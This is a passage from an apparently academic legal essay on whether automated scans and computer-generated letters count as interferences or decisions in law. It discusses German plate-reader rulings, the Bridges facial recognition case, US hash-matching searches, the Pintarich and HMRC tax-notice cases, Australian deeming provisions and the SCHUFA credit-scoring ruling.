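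The drivers won, because neither state's statute said what the police could use the readers for. But the court also held that a scan does not interfere with a driver's rights if the comparison is immediate and finds no match, and both the law and the technology ensure that the plate number stays anonymous and is deleted at once without a trace. The judges reasoned that the right exists because the state can store information about people, combine it and use it against them later, which it cannot do with a number it has deleted. On this view, the interference begins when the system keeps a plate number and the police could act on it.

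The judges went further than Hesse's government had asked. The government accepted that a scan with no match was an interference and argued only that it was about as slight as an interference can be. In *Kennzeichenfahndung vorerst gestoppt*, a comment for the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, Lüders objected that the judges' reasoning could also allow the police to film all passers-by and compare their faces with a database. He thought that many people would stay away from such places and that the judges should have seen this.

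The Bavarian driver sued three months after the ruling and lost in three courts. The second, the Bavarian Higher Administrative Court, thought that a misread plate did interfere with his rights, since the system kept it and showed it to an officer, but held that the law justified this. The third, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, held that a misread plate did not interfere with his rights, because an officer who glances at one is only correcting the machine and has neither the authority nor any reason to look up the owner. For scans with no match, it relied on a finding that no human could access the data, which is the human-awareness argument that Boyden and Macnish make about email.

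Because the driver's plate was not on any list, the judges concluded that nothing could happen to him that counted as an interference. They therefore never considered whether Bavaria's statute was constitutional. Under this approach, only someone whose plate was on a list could challenge the scanning, and that person would probably not know about it because it was secret.

### What changed in 2018

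The driver took his case to the Federal Constitutional Court. In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), the court held that the police interfere with the rights of everyone whose plate they scan, even if they delete the record immediately, and said that it was abandoning its earlier view. The judges divided five to two on this point.

Under the standard used in both rulings, a person counts as directly affected if the authorities' interest in the data is already specific enough. The judges applied it in 2008 by looking at what happened to the plate data after the scan, and in 2018 by looking at why the police had wanted it. The 2018 ruling kept an exception for data that a system picks up unintentionally, for purely technical reasons, and discards without anyone having wanted it. That exception does not cover innocent drivers scanned by a plate reader. The police want every plate,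 if only for a second, because they cannot find the wanted cars without checking all the others.

The judges said that the police have checked a driver even if his plate isn't listed and nothing happens to him, and that he can drive on undisturbed only because their files contain nothing relevant about him. They said it made no difference that only a machine had looked, except that automation greatly increases what the police can do. In a free society, they said, people should be able to move about without having to prove that they are law-abiding.

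The ruling rejects the mental-state test, at least in the version that requires a person to look at each plate. It also rejects the effects test, unless being checked counts as an effect. A mental element remains, because the ruling depends on what the police wanted when they set up the reader. Judge Illston took a similar approach to ConverseNow's intent.

The three positions differ enormously in how many scans they count. The table applies them to the monthly figures from 2011.

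| What counts as an interference | Court | Scans counted | Scans left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine matches only | Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2014 | 500 to 600 | Almost all of the 8 million |
| All alerts, including misread plates | Bavarian Higher Administrative Court, 2012 | 40,000 to 50,000 | About 7.95 million |
| Every scan | Federal Constitutional Court, 2018 | About 8 million | None |

The 2018 ruling is least convincing on speed cameras. A speed camera also checks every driver, and each one drives on undisturbed only if the check finds nothing. The court held that speed cameras are different because they measure speed without recording plates and take a photograph only when someone breaks the limit. It added that they target dangerous behaviour. The result may be right, but it means that a check counts as an interference only if it uses data that identify the person.

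Under the 2018 ruling, whether a person sees the data affects only how serious the interference is. The court considered it much less serious because the system deletes the data within seconds and nobody learns of them, but more serious because the scanning is secret and covers huge numbers of people who have given the police no reason to check them. Overall, the judges called it an interference of considerable weight. Bavaria could go on scanning, but it had to limit the purposes to protecting things such as life, liberty or valuable property, and to record its reasons each time. Its statute had allowed scanning to avert any danger, and the court gave Bavaria until the end of 2019 to correct this and other faults.

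### Faces in Cardiff

A case like Lüders's example reached a British court about ten years later. South Wales Police had been testing a system that picks out faces from a live camera feed and compares them with a watchlist. The software automatically deletes any face that doesn't match, while an officer reviews the two images in any match and decides whether to act. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained about two occasions when he had been near the cameras, in Cardiff just before Christmas 2017 and at a protest the following March. He was not on a watchlist either time, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Court of Appeal decides partially in favour of Bridges*.

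The case depended on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal* explains that the Divisional Court, which heard the case first, held in 2019 that scanning Bridges had interfered with his rights but that the police were justified. The judges thought the scan counted as an interference even though the system discarded his facial data almost at once and never showed it to an officer. They reached the same conclusion as the German court nine months earlier, but mostly because of the kind of data involved. A face, unlike a number plate, is part of a person's body, and software can turn it into a measurement that identifies them anywhere.

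In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal reversed the result. It declared that the scanning engaged Article 8 and was unlawful, because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology. As in Germany, the ruling required better rules but did not ban the scanning. Nobody could have demanded those rules if a scan with no match had no legal significance.

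Bridges lost on one point, his argument that the judges should weigh the benefits of the scanning against its effect on everyone in the crowd and not only on him. They held that the effect on each person was negligible and did not become weightier because many people shared it. The German court, by contrast, had treated the number of people as one of the things that made plate scanning serious. The British approach makes sense if a scan of 50,000 people is 50,000 tiny acts, but if the police have done one thing by searching a city centre, it seems odd to measure that search by its effect on one person.

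UK Police Law Blog's *Let’s face it* uses the role test, without naming it, to make the case for the police. It suggests that nobody could object if a force posted scores of officers with perfect memories at a public event to look out for up to 800 wanted people, so a computer should be allowed to do the same job more cheaply. One answer is that no force has such officers, and the computer can compare 50 faces a second. Most people would also say that officers who compared every face in the crowd with their list were checking everyone, so the comparison may show that the check is acceptable, but not that no check took place.

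Germany's constitutional court had not ruled on face recognition when the chapter *Facial recognition technologies in the public sector* was published. The chapter argues that the court's number-plate ruling should apply even more strongly to faces. In that ruling, the court had counted it somewhat in the police's favour that they scanned plates rather than faces.

### Traffic data

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view of communications data in *La Quadrature du Net*, decided in October 2020. French law allowed the government to make telecoms companies run automated analysis on their customers' traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where. The software looked for patterns that might point to a terrorist threat. France argued that the analysis did not identify anybody, because the authorities learned a person's identity only if the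 software flagged them.

The judges answered that the authorities could later identify anyone in the data, so the analysis processed the personal data of every customer. They called this a particularly serious interference because it covered people without even a remote connection to terrorism. A state may use such analysis only when it faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable, and only for as long as is strictly necessary. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision to use it.

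The judges also required a person to re-examine every positive result before the authorities act against anyone. This check protects people from the machine's mistakes, whereas Posner thought the threat to privacy began with the human officer. Both can be true, as in Bavaria, where officers checking the alerts look at 40,000 or more misread plates a month that the police have no interest in. Without those checks, the police might have stopped that many cars by mistake.

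### Is the scan itself an exercise of power?

The best argument for the 2008 view is that a scan with no match has no lasting effect. A second later, no record or memory of it remains, and the driver is where he would have been without it. Treating such a scan as an interference may also do some harm, because a police force that has to justify it even when nobody sees the data has less reason to design systems that keep the data from being seen. And the scanning is useful, even with only one genuine match in 15,000 scans. Bavaria's government reports that a plate reader led police to a driver wanted for arrest in Belgium over activities linked to terrorism.

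The opposing argument is that the police control the list. A driver with no match differs from a driver with one only by an entry in a police file, and the police can change that file whenever they like. Bavaria sometimes added special files for particular occasions, such as one of people considered violent at sports events. A driver who passed unnoticed on Friday could therefore set off an alert on Saturday, with the same camera and software. If only matches count, courts can consider whether each person belonged on the list, but not whether the police should be checking everybody on that road, which people with no match have the most reason to question.

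This second argument seems stronger, as long as it is kept narrow. It shows that the police used a power over the driver and should have to give a reason for it. It doesn't show that he was harmed, and the German court's remark about people feeling constantly watched is weak, since the drivers did not know about the cameras. The reason need not be very weighty when the plate is deleted within a second. The 2008 judges could reply that a legislature can regulate cameras without calling every scan an interference with a constitutional right. But Hesse's statute let the police scan any public road at any time without a particular reason, which shows how little its legislature might restrict them if left alone.

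### Matching files by their hashes

In American court cases about images of child sexual abuse, it is the police who say that a computer has already looked at the files. Companies such as Google and Microsoft search their customers' files for known images by comparing hashes.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, while changing a single pixel of a picture normally produces a completely different one. Nobody can rebuild the picture from its hash, but anyone who has the hash can recognise an exact copy. Some systems, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA, use a looser kind of hash that also recognises resized or slightly altered copies, which catches more of them but makes errors more likely.

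Hashing does not always conceal the original data. Bavaria's plate readers kept a log of hashed plates, and the driver argued that somebody could recover the plates without much effort. He had a point, because there are few enough possible plates for a computer to hash every one and compare the results with the log. This would not work for photographs because there are far too many possible images.

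In *United States v. Wilson*, Google's software found that four images attached to Luke Wilson's email had the same hashes as images that Google employees had viewed and classified as child sexual abuse. Google sent the files to the national clearing house for such reports, with a code for the type of image. No one at Google or the clearing house had opened Wilson's copies. A San Diego police officer then opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

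The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but only by the government. If a private company searches someone's property and hands over what it finds, the police may repeat the search without a warrant as long as they go no further than the company did. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents, who reopened it. The Supreme Court upheld the second search because the agents were virtually certain to find only what the employees had described. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), employees of a company that had received boxes of film by mistake saw from the labels that the films were probably obscene, but did not watch them. FBI agents then watched the films without a warrant, and the Court held that they had needed one.

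### Had anyone already looked?

The question in *Wilson* was whether a matching hash is more like seeing the powder or reading the label. Two federal appeals courts had already said it was like seeing the powder. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that a detective who opened files flagged by PhotoDNA had only confirmed what the match already showed. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that someone at Google had once viewed the same image and that the match made it virtually certain what the detective would find. The defendant had not disputed that the matching was reliable. In 2020, a California appeals court upheld the search of Wilson's own files in his appeal against a separate state conviction.

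The Ninth Circuit disagreed in September 2021 and threw out his federal conviction. It held that the officer had learned more than Google had told him, since a code for a category of image doesn't describe what a particular picture shows. It also held that the officer had gone further than Google, where nobody had opened the files. When the government argued that Google's employees had seen identical pictures, the judges answered that those were other people's copies, and that looking at one person's files doesn't take away another person's rights in his own.

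That last point is hardest to accept when the file is an exact copy. If two files are identical bit for bit, someone who has studied one already knows everything in the other, but she knows nothing about its owner except that he has it. The Ninth Circuit's argument is stronger when the match is approximate, or when the government has not shown how the company's software works, because the officer is then finding out whether the match was correct.

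In October 2024 the Second Circuit sided with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher*, but it upheld the conviction because the police had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. That left the federal appeals courts divided two against two. Unless the Supreme Court settles the matter, the need for a warrant depends on where the case is heard. Requiring one places only a modest burden on the police, since a reliable match is strong evidence to put before a judge.

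In Posner's argument and the Gmail dispute, those who wanted to scan said that a computer's scan was not a look. In *Wilson*, by contrast, the prosecution needed the match to count as a look, so that the officer's own look would add nothing. Anyone who thinks a scan is harmless until a person learns something ought to side with Wilson, because the officer was the first person to see what was in his files. The German court avoids this choice by treating recording a plate, comparing it and later using it as separate interferences, each of which the state must justify. American law requires no justification for the first stage when a private company carries it out. Google had compared its other customers' files with the same list, but no one asked the judges how this had affected the people whose files did not match.

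## Tax letters written by computer: does an official decision need a mental process?

Tax authorities often let a computer send people letters that no official has read, whereas an officer checks a number-plate reader's match before the police stop the car. The letters can tell people what they owe or make them liable to penalties. Courts in Australia and Britain have had to rule on whether a tax authority has decided or ordered anything when its computer sends such a letter.

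### The letter to Joseph Pintarich

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of Australian tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$821,000 was tax and A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the ATO to waive all the interest. A statute allows this in some cases, for example if the Commissioner of Taxation is satisfied that special circumstances make it fair and reasonable.

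The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who spoke to Pintarich by telephone in early December. The first judgment in the case, the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), gives both men's accounts of the call. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February 2015 "it will all be over and done with", and remembered asking for that in writing so he could take it to his bank. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that he wanted the tax paid in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest.

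Celantano entered a payment of A$821,762.75 in the ATO's system and keyed some information into a bulk-letter template. On December 8 the ATO sent Pintarich the resulting letter, in the name of a Deputy Commissioner. The letter said the ATO agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by January 30, 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. Celantano had not read the letter. He later told the court there were "hundreds of template letters around", and he could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into this one. He had not meant to waive the interest and wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much.

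Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him the money, and he paid on time. But the ATO's statements continued to show a growing debt. In May 2015 the ATO refused to waive most of the interest and demanded A$344,604.90 within 14 days. In August it told him that it had sent the December letter by mistake. A year later it waived part of the interest, partly because it had wrongly told him that the lump sum would clear his debt.

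Pintarich argued that the ATO had already used its power in December 2014 to waive the interest, so it could not use the power again in 2016 to waive less. Both sides accepted that he would be right if the December letter was a decision about the interest. The court therefore had to determine whether anyone had made such a decision.

### A conclusion and an outward expression

The trial judge ruled for the ATO, partly because he did not read the letter as an answer to the request for a waiver. On appeal, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges disagreed with that reading. They thought the letter naturally meant that the ATO would accept the lump sum in full settlement of the tax and the interest, but Pintarich still lost the appeal by two to one.

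Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had reached the conclusion that the interest should be waived. Celantano, the only official considering the request, had concluded only that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay.

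The majority took this definition from a case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the staff for processing, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments. The judge held that they had arrived too late, because a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then doing something that makes it final. Nobody doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind, so the judge did not need to consider what would happen if he hadn't. The *Pintarich* majority acknowledged the difference but saw no reason not to apply the definition to a waiver of interest.

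The *Pintarich* majority also had to deal with a case that pointed the other way. Two organisations had asked a council in Western Australia for permission to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The council granted one application, and a court held that it had thereby decided to refuse the other, whether or not anyone had thought about refusing it. The majority answered that granting one application necessarily meant refusing the other. They added that the polo dispute was about whether the unsuccessful applicant had a right of review, and accepted that their own definition might not suit every legal question.

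This is a strict form of the mental-state test. Celantano had thought about Pintarich and deliberately had a letter sent to him, but the majority required an official to have reached a conclusion specifically about the interest.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr thought the court should ask whether the letter came out of the ATO's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano was doing his job at the ATO and had the authority to grant the request. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong contents, and signs and sends it without checking. That official has still made the decision in the letter. Similarly, a court order that fails to express what the judge intended is still an order, and someone has to get it corrected. Kerr accepted that some documents are too absurd to count as decisions, such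 as a tax demand from a dog catcher.

He also found it artificial for the ATO to accept that the letter contained its decision to give Pintarich more time, but deny that it contained a decision about the interest.

In the best-known part of the dissent, Kerr wrote that the usual description of a decision, in which a person reaches a conclusion and then expresses it in an outward act, may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Australian departments already used computers to make decisions in bulk, and people became involved only if somebody asked for a review.

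That point is less relevant to Pintarich's case than it seems. The ATO's template filled in a standard letter and did not work out whether he deserved a waiver. A careless typist could have caused the same trouble before computers. The strongest part of the dissent is about who should bear the risk of an official mistake, and it applies equally to letters written by hand.

### Testing the majority's rule

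A person who receives an official letter cannot tell what was in the official's mind. The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair, and that people might be unable to rely on letters from government agencies. They thought the problem would rarely arise, and said that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. This is a weak safeguard, because the agency holds the evidence. Celantano's note from the time supported his account, but if an officer had kept no notes, the taxpayer would have little to test the officer's word against.

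Other legal rules protect people who rely on what they are told. The judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the ATO was estopped, meaning it could not go back on a statement he had relied on. His lawyers then tried to add both arguments. All three judges refused to allow this, because the ATO might have called different evidence if he had raised them at the trial. The court therefore did not decide whether a taxpayer in his position could win on either ground.

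The majority's view has some merit. The lump sum was about A$318,000 less than the November statement, and no official had chosen to give that money up. Parliament had allowed a waiver only if the Commissioner was satisfied about particular things, and nobody was. But Kerr's approach would not bind the state to every misprint, because Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a seriously flawed decision as having no legal effect and make it again. The ATO chose not to argue that it could do this, so the judges could not rule for it on that basis. If it had, the dispute would have been about what was legally wrong with the decision. That seems a better question than what Celantano was thinking, because a taxpayer can answer it without knowing an official's thoughts.

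The majority's rule fits even less well when no officer forms a view. Suppose the ATO let a program grant and refuse waivers without any official looking at them. Under the majority's definition, the program would never make a decision, however accurate it was. Someone who wanted to challenge a refusal might be told there was no decision to challenge, although the majority's remarks about the polo case leave room for a court to avoid that result.

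The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls this a missed opportunity. She cites a list of 29 provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that already allowed computers to make decisions for officials, and doubts that cases like Pintarich's will stay rare. After the refusal, a senator asked the ATO's leaders how taxpayers could rely on its letters, and one leader promised steps to make computer-generated letters reliable.

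### An officer of flesh and blood

In Britain, it was taxpayers who argued that a computer's letter did not count. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, can penalise someone for filing a return late only if it has first sent them a notice to file. Under the Taxes Management Act 1970, the notice must come from "an officer of the Board", in practice an HMRC officer. HMRC's computers had been producing these notices for years.

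In *An officer and an automaton*, the tax lawyer Keith Gordon (2020) traces HMRC's first public defeat to the *Khan Properties* case of 2017, which concerned a different penalty. He explains that he had already brought a string of similar cases in which HMRC withdrew the penalties before a hearing. In *Khan Properties*, the statute said that an authorised officer could impose the penalty, and the judge found that a computer had imposed it.

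The following year, another judge cancelled the late-filing penalties of Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw. He compared the power to send a notice to a power that belonged to a "flesh and blood" officer, and he expected a named officer to have signed the notice. HMRC had shown him computer records and an unsigned specimen letter. He pointed out that the letter used "we", where an officer might have written "I".

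HMRC won its appeal to the Upper Tribunal in *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Rogers and Shaw* (2019), partly on the procedural ground that neither man had argued that his notice was invalid and HMRC had had no chance to answer the point. The tribunal also disagreed with the decision under appeal about the law, holding that an HMRC officer must have authorised the notice but need not be identified. A police constable, for example, could not require someone to file a tax return, because constables have no such authority.

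HMRC then explained that a team of officers chooses criteria for who has to file a return, and a computer searches HMRC's database for people who meet them. Officers check a sample of 200 cases. HMRC sends the electronic notices itself and pays a contractor to post the paper ones. The tribunal accepted that no identified officer had decided to send a notice to Rogers or Shaw, but thought it enough that officers had chosen the criteria. It said the law does not require officers "personally to place stamped letters in post-boxes".

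Judge Illston reasoned similarly about the pizza order when she treated ConverseNow's general decision to process calls as an intention to intercept them. The tribunal still required human thought, but the thought could be about a rule and come long before the letter.

That works well for a notice to file, because the criteria determine who should get one. It would not have worked for Pintarich's request, because an officer drafting general criteria could not have weighed his reasons in advance. He blamed his late returns on a twelve-year divorce and a trustee who had mishandled his property.

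### A statute that had always been in force

After the ruling, HMRC might have to explain its system again whenever a taxpayer challenged a notice because, as Gordon pointed out, evidence in one case does not count in another. The government had already announced in October 2019, before the Upper Tribunal heard *Rogers and Shaw*, that it would change the law.

In July 2020, Parliament passed the *Finance Act 2020*. Section 103 provides that HMRC may do anything a tax officer can do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same effect as if an officer had done it. The section "is treated as always having been in force", except for taxpayers who had won on the point before March 11, 2020, and whose victory still stood on that date. HMRC described the change as a technical clarification. Gordon had urged the government to apply any new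 rule only to future notices.

In April 2013, HMRC sent Peter Marano a notice to file a tax return, and he missed the deadline. In March 2017 it assessed his tax at £5,744,219 and added a late-filing penalty of £574,422. Marano challenged HMRC to prove that an officer had been involved. HMRC produced computer records of the notice and the penalties, but nothing that explained what any officer had done.

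The first tribunal ruled against Marano in April 2020. It inferred that officers must have had the system programmed to send the 2013 notice, since the alternatives were that someone had hacked the system or that an artificial intelligence was running it. On appeal, the Upper Tribunal called this inference speculation and said that Marano would have won under *Rogers and Shaw*. But he lost because Parliament had passed section 103 three months after the first ruling, and it applied retrospectively to his notice.

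The Court of Appeal upheld that result in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024). HMRC no longer has to prove that an officer was involved, only that the notice came from HMRC, which Marano did not dispute. Lady Justice Asplin relied mainly on the plain words of the section. She added that the exception for taxpayers who had already won would have been unnecessary if HMRC still had to prove that an officer was involved.

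The notice itself does not seem to have done Marano a great injustice, since he accepted that the return had reached him. The objection to what Parliament did is that it took away a defence that was good when HMRC imposed the penalty and that he was still relying on in court.

Asplin said that the court was not deciding whether section 103 would allow a process with no human involvement at all, and that the section "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". Both sides had agreed that HMRC's computers do not make decisions themselves. Her remarks are hard to reconcile with the ruling, which assumes that people are involved in every notice but does not require HMRC to show this. If HMRC let a machine-learning system choose whom to penalise, a taxpayer would have to discover this before anyone could ask whether the section permits it. The section's wording does not rule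 out such a system, so a court would have to find any limit in the section's purpose.

### Treating the computer's decision as the minister's

Australia has dealt with the same problem one statute at a time, through deeming provisions, which treat a computer's output as the act of an official or public body. Section 495A of the Migration Act lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats the minister as having made them. Justice Kerr cited a similar provision in the Business Names Registration Act 2011.

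The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal legislation, describes the usual form of provisions for automated decisions in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025). The statute authorises a senior person, such as a minister or the head of a department, to arrange for the use of the system. It also names somebody, often the same person, who counts as having made the system's decisions. Whoever arranges for the system must take reasonable steps to ensure that it makes only decisions a human could validly make under the same law. That person should also be able to replace a decision that is not "the correct or preferable one". Section 103 names nobody and has none of these other safeguards, yet it covers almost everything a tax officer can do.

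A deeming provision settles whether the decision is valid, so neither an applicant contesting a refusal nor a department trying to disown a grant can object that no official thought about it. It also identifies whose decision the applicant should challenge. European data protection law, by contrast, restricts the use of solely automated decisions.

The provision does not make anybody think about the case. The law may say that a minister refused a visa to someone the minister has never heard of. This hardly matters for a fixed £100 penalty, because there is little to weigh once someone has missed the deadline. It matters much more for a power like the one in *Pintarich*, which depends on whether a waiver would be fair and reasonable. If a program refused a waiver, a deeming provision could make the refusal the Commissioner's own, but the taxpayer could still ask who had considered his reasons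 for requesting it.

One possible answer is that the people who wrote the program considered them in advance. But an official with discretion normally has to be willing to depart from a general policy when an individual case calls for it, and a program that applies fixed rules cannot do that. OPC warns that Senate committees look for systems that act as "a fetter on discretionary power" in this way. Its 2025 note nonetheless suggested that agencies might write procedures setting out when the usual decision-maker "would always be satisfied" about something. A shorter revision, OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), drops that suggestion and tells agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a law that would let a system exercise discretion.

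Another answer, based on the role test, is that the program itself weighed the reasons. This becomes more plausible as software gets better at reading letters like the one Pintarich's accountant wrote. But the standard clause establishes only whose decision it is, not that running a program amounts to considering someone's circumstances.

A deeming provision might not have helped Pintarich either. It applies when a program makes a decision, and the ATO's template had only reported a decision that nobody had made. A court would have had to work out what it means for a program to decide something when it has no mental process. Even if he had won on that point, the usual power to replace a computer's decision might have let the ATO substitute a refusal. Under section 495B of the Migration Act, by contrast, the minister may replace a computer's decision only with one more favourable to the applicant.

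The rules differ most in what a person must have thought about before the computer's letter can take effect.

| Rule | What makes the letter count | What a person must have thought about |
|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich*, majority | An official reached a conclusion and expressed it | The taxpayer's own request |
| *Pintarich*, Justice Kerr | An authorised officer sent what outsiders would take for a decision | Not necessarily what the letter says |
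| *Rogers and Shaw* | HMRC officers authorised it | The criteria for sending notices |
| Section 103, as applied in *Marano* | It came from HMRC | Nothing that HMRC has to prove |
| Australian deeming provisions | A program made the decision under an authorised arrangement | Whether to use a program for that kind of decision |

### Assessors who cannot overrule the computer

A dispute over care for older Australians raises the reverse of the problem in *Pintarich*. Since late 2025, assessors have entered information about each person's needs into the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, the tool uses a rules-based algorithm to place people in different funding levels. A qualified assessor forms a view about each person, but the computer's result stands even if the assessor thinks it is wrong.

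Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,000 people had asked for a review and that the government had promised to let humans overrule the aged care assessment tool. The minister responsible said that the tool was not artificial intelligence. That may be true of a rules-based program, but it does not answer the complaint that nobody can correct it. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported that senators had backed a bill to give assessors the power to overturn the tool's results.

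The law had still not changed by late October, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report on the tool. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the health department had administered the tool unreasonably, and recommended a law allowing officials to replace a clinically inappropriate result. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional cases in January 2027. The Ombudsman's report supports a power to correct errors but does not show how common they are, because the Ombudsman did not test how often the tool gets people's needs wrong.

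Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The idea for one came from the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. In 2023 the commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to its *Automated decision-making reform*. OPC's 2025 note said the department was drawing up standard provisions that other statutes could adopt. But as late as July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had given the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework.

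Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on September 7, 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, with a power to override them, and give people a right to a fast review. A summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that the bill would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. This goes further than a deeming provision because it covers who exercises the discretion as well as whose decision it is.

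The bill is unlikely to pass. According to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government prefers to develop its own safeguards and was still consulting on them in September. From December 10, 2026, a smaller reform described in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) will require privacy policies to include key details about the use of automated decisions. People may learn from these policies that a computer makes a decision, but the reform does not give any official the power to change it.

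## Credit scores in European law: when does a score become a decision?

Unlike the Australian deeming provisions, European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, whether a government or a company uses it. The restriction is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. The restriction is hard to apply to credit scores because the company that calculates a score is usually not the company that refuses the loan.

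### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision that meets both conditions is a solely automated decision.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, an explanatory paragraph in its preamble, says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment in which no person takes part. In both cases a computer can make a decision without anyone reaching a conclusion about the applicant.

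Companies could seemingly avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". The EU's national data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. They said that human involvement must be meaningful, not just a formality, so the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

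A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract. A similarly significant effect need not involve any right. Refusing someone a loan can be serious enough, as the recital's first example shows, even though nobody has a right to one. The freeze on the bank customer's account in the earlier example seems to meet the whole description.

The bank might still have a defence, because Article 22 has three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Recital 71 mentions fraud monitoring as something a law might authorise. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation responsible for the data must at least let the person give her view, contest the decision and have a human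 intervene. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### Who refused the loan?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had sent the lender negative information about her.

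SCHUFA sells businesses predictions of how people will behave, such as whether they will repay a loan. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they have. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she thought were wrong. Nathan Genicot reports in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent. The company described its method in broad terms but said that the factors it had considered and their weights were trade secrets.

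She complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, who rejected the complaint, and she challenged the rejection in a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could be a solely automated decision. The lender took no part in the case.

SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. People usually talk about expert advice this way. A surveyor who values a house at less than the asking price has not refused anyone a mortgage, even if the bank refuses one because of the valuation. Similarly, SCHUFA lends no money and cannot stop a bank from lending.

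The CJEU nevertheless held that calculating the score is itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. They found that the processing was automated because SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling, the GDPR's term for using personal data automatically to evaluate someone. They based the effect on OQ on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

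Genicot notes that the judges seem to have swapped two of these steps. Everyone agreed that refusing a loan significantly affects the applicant, and the dispute was about whether the score or the refusal was the decision. But the judges discussed the lender's reliance on the score only when they considered effect. They were applying the effects test, because they counted SCHUFA's calculation as a decision based on what happened to people with low scores. The CJEU did not ask whether anyone at SCHUFA had reached a conclusion about OQ, whereas the majority in *Pintarich* had looked for a conclusion in an official's mind.

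The ruling also changes how much a loan officer's review matters. If the bank's refusal is the decision, her proper study of the file takes that decision outside Article 22. Her review cannot have this effect if the score is the decision, because SCHUFA's computer produced the score before she received the file. Her independence then matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank draws on scores.

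For SCHUFA, more was at stake than having to answer OQ's questions. The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so producing such scores is unlawful unless an exception covers it. The only possible exception the Wiesbaden court had identified was a section of German data protection law on scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this section was sufficient, partly because it regulates how businesses use scores and not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that if the section was invalid, SCHUFA would automatically be breaking the law.

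### A right that nobody has to honour

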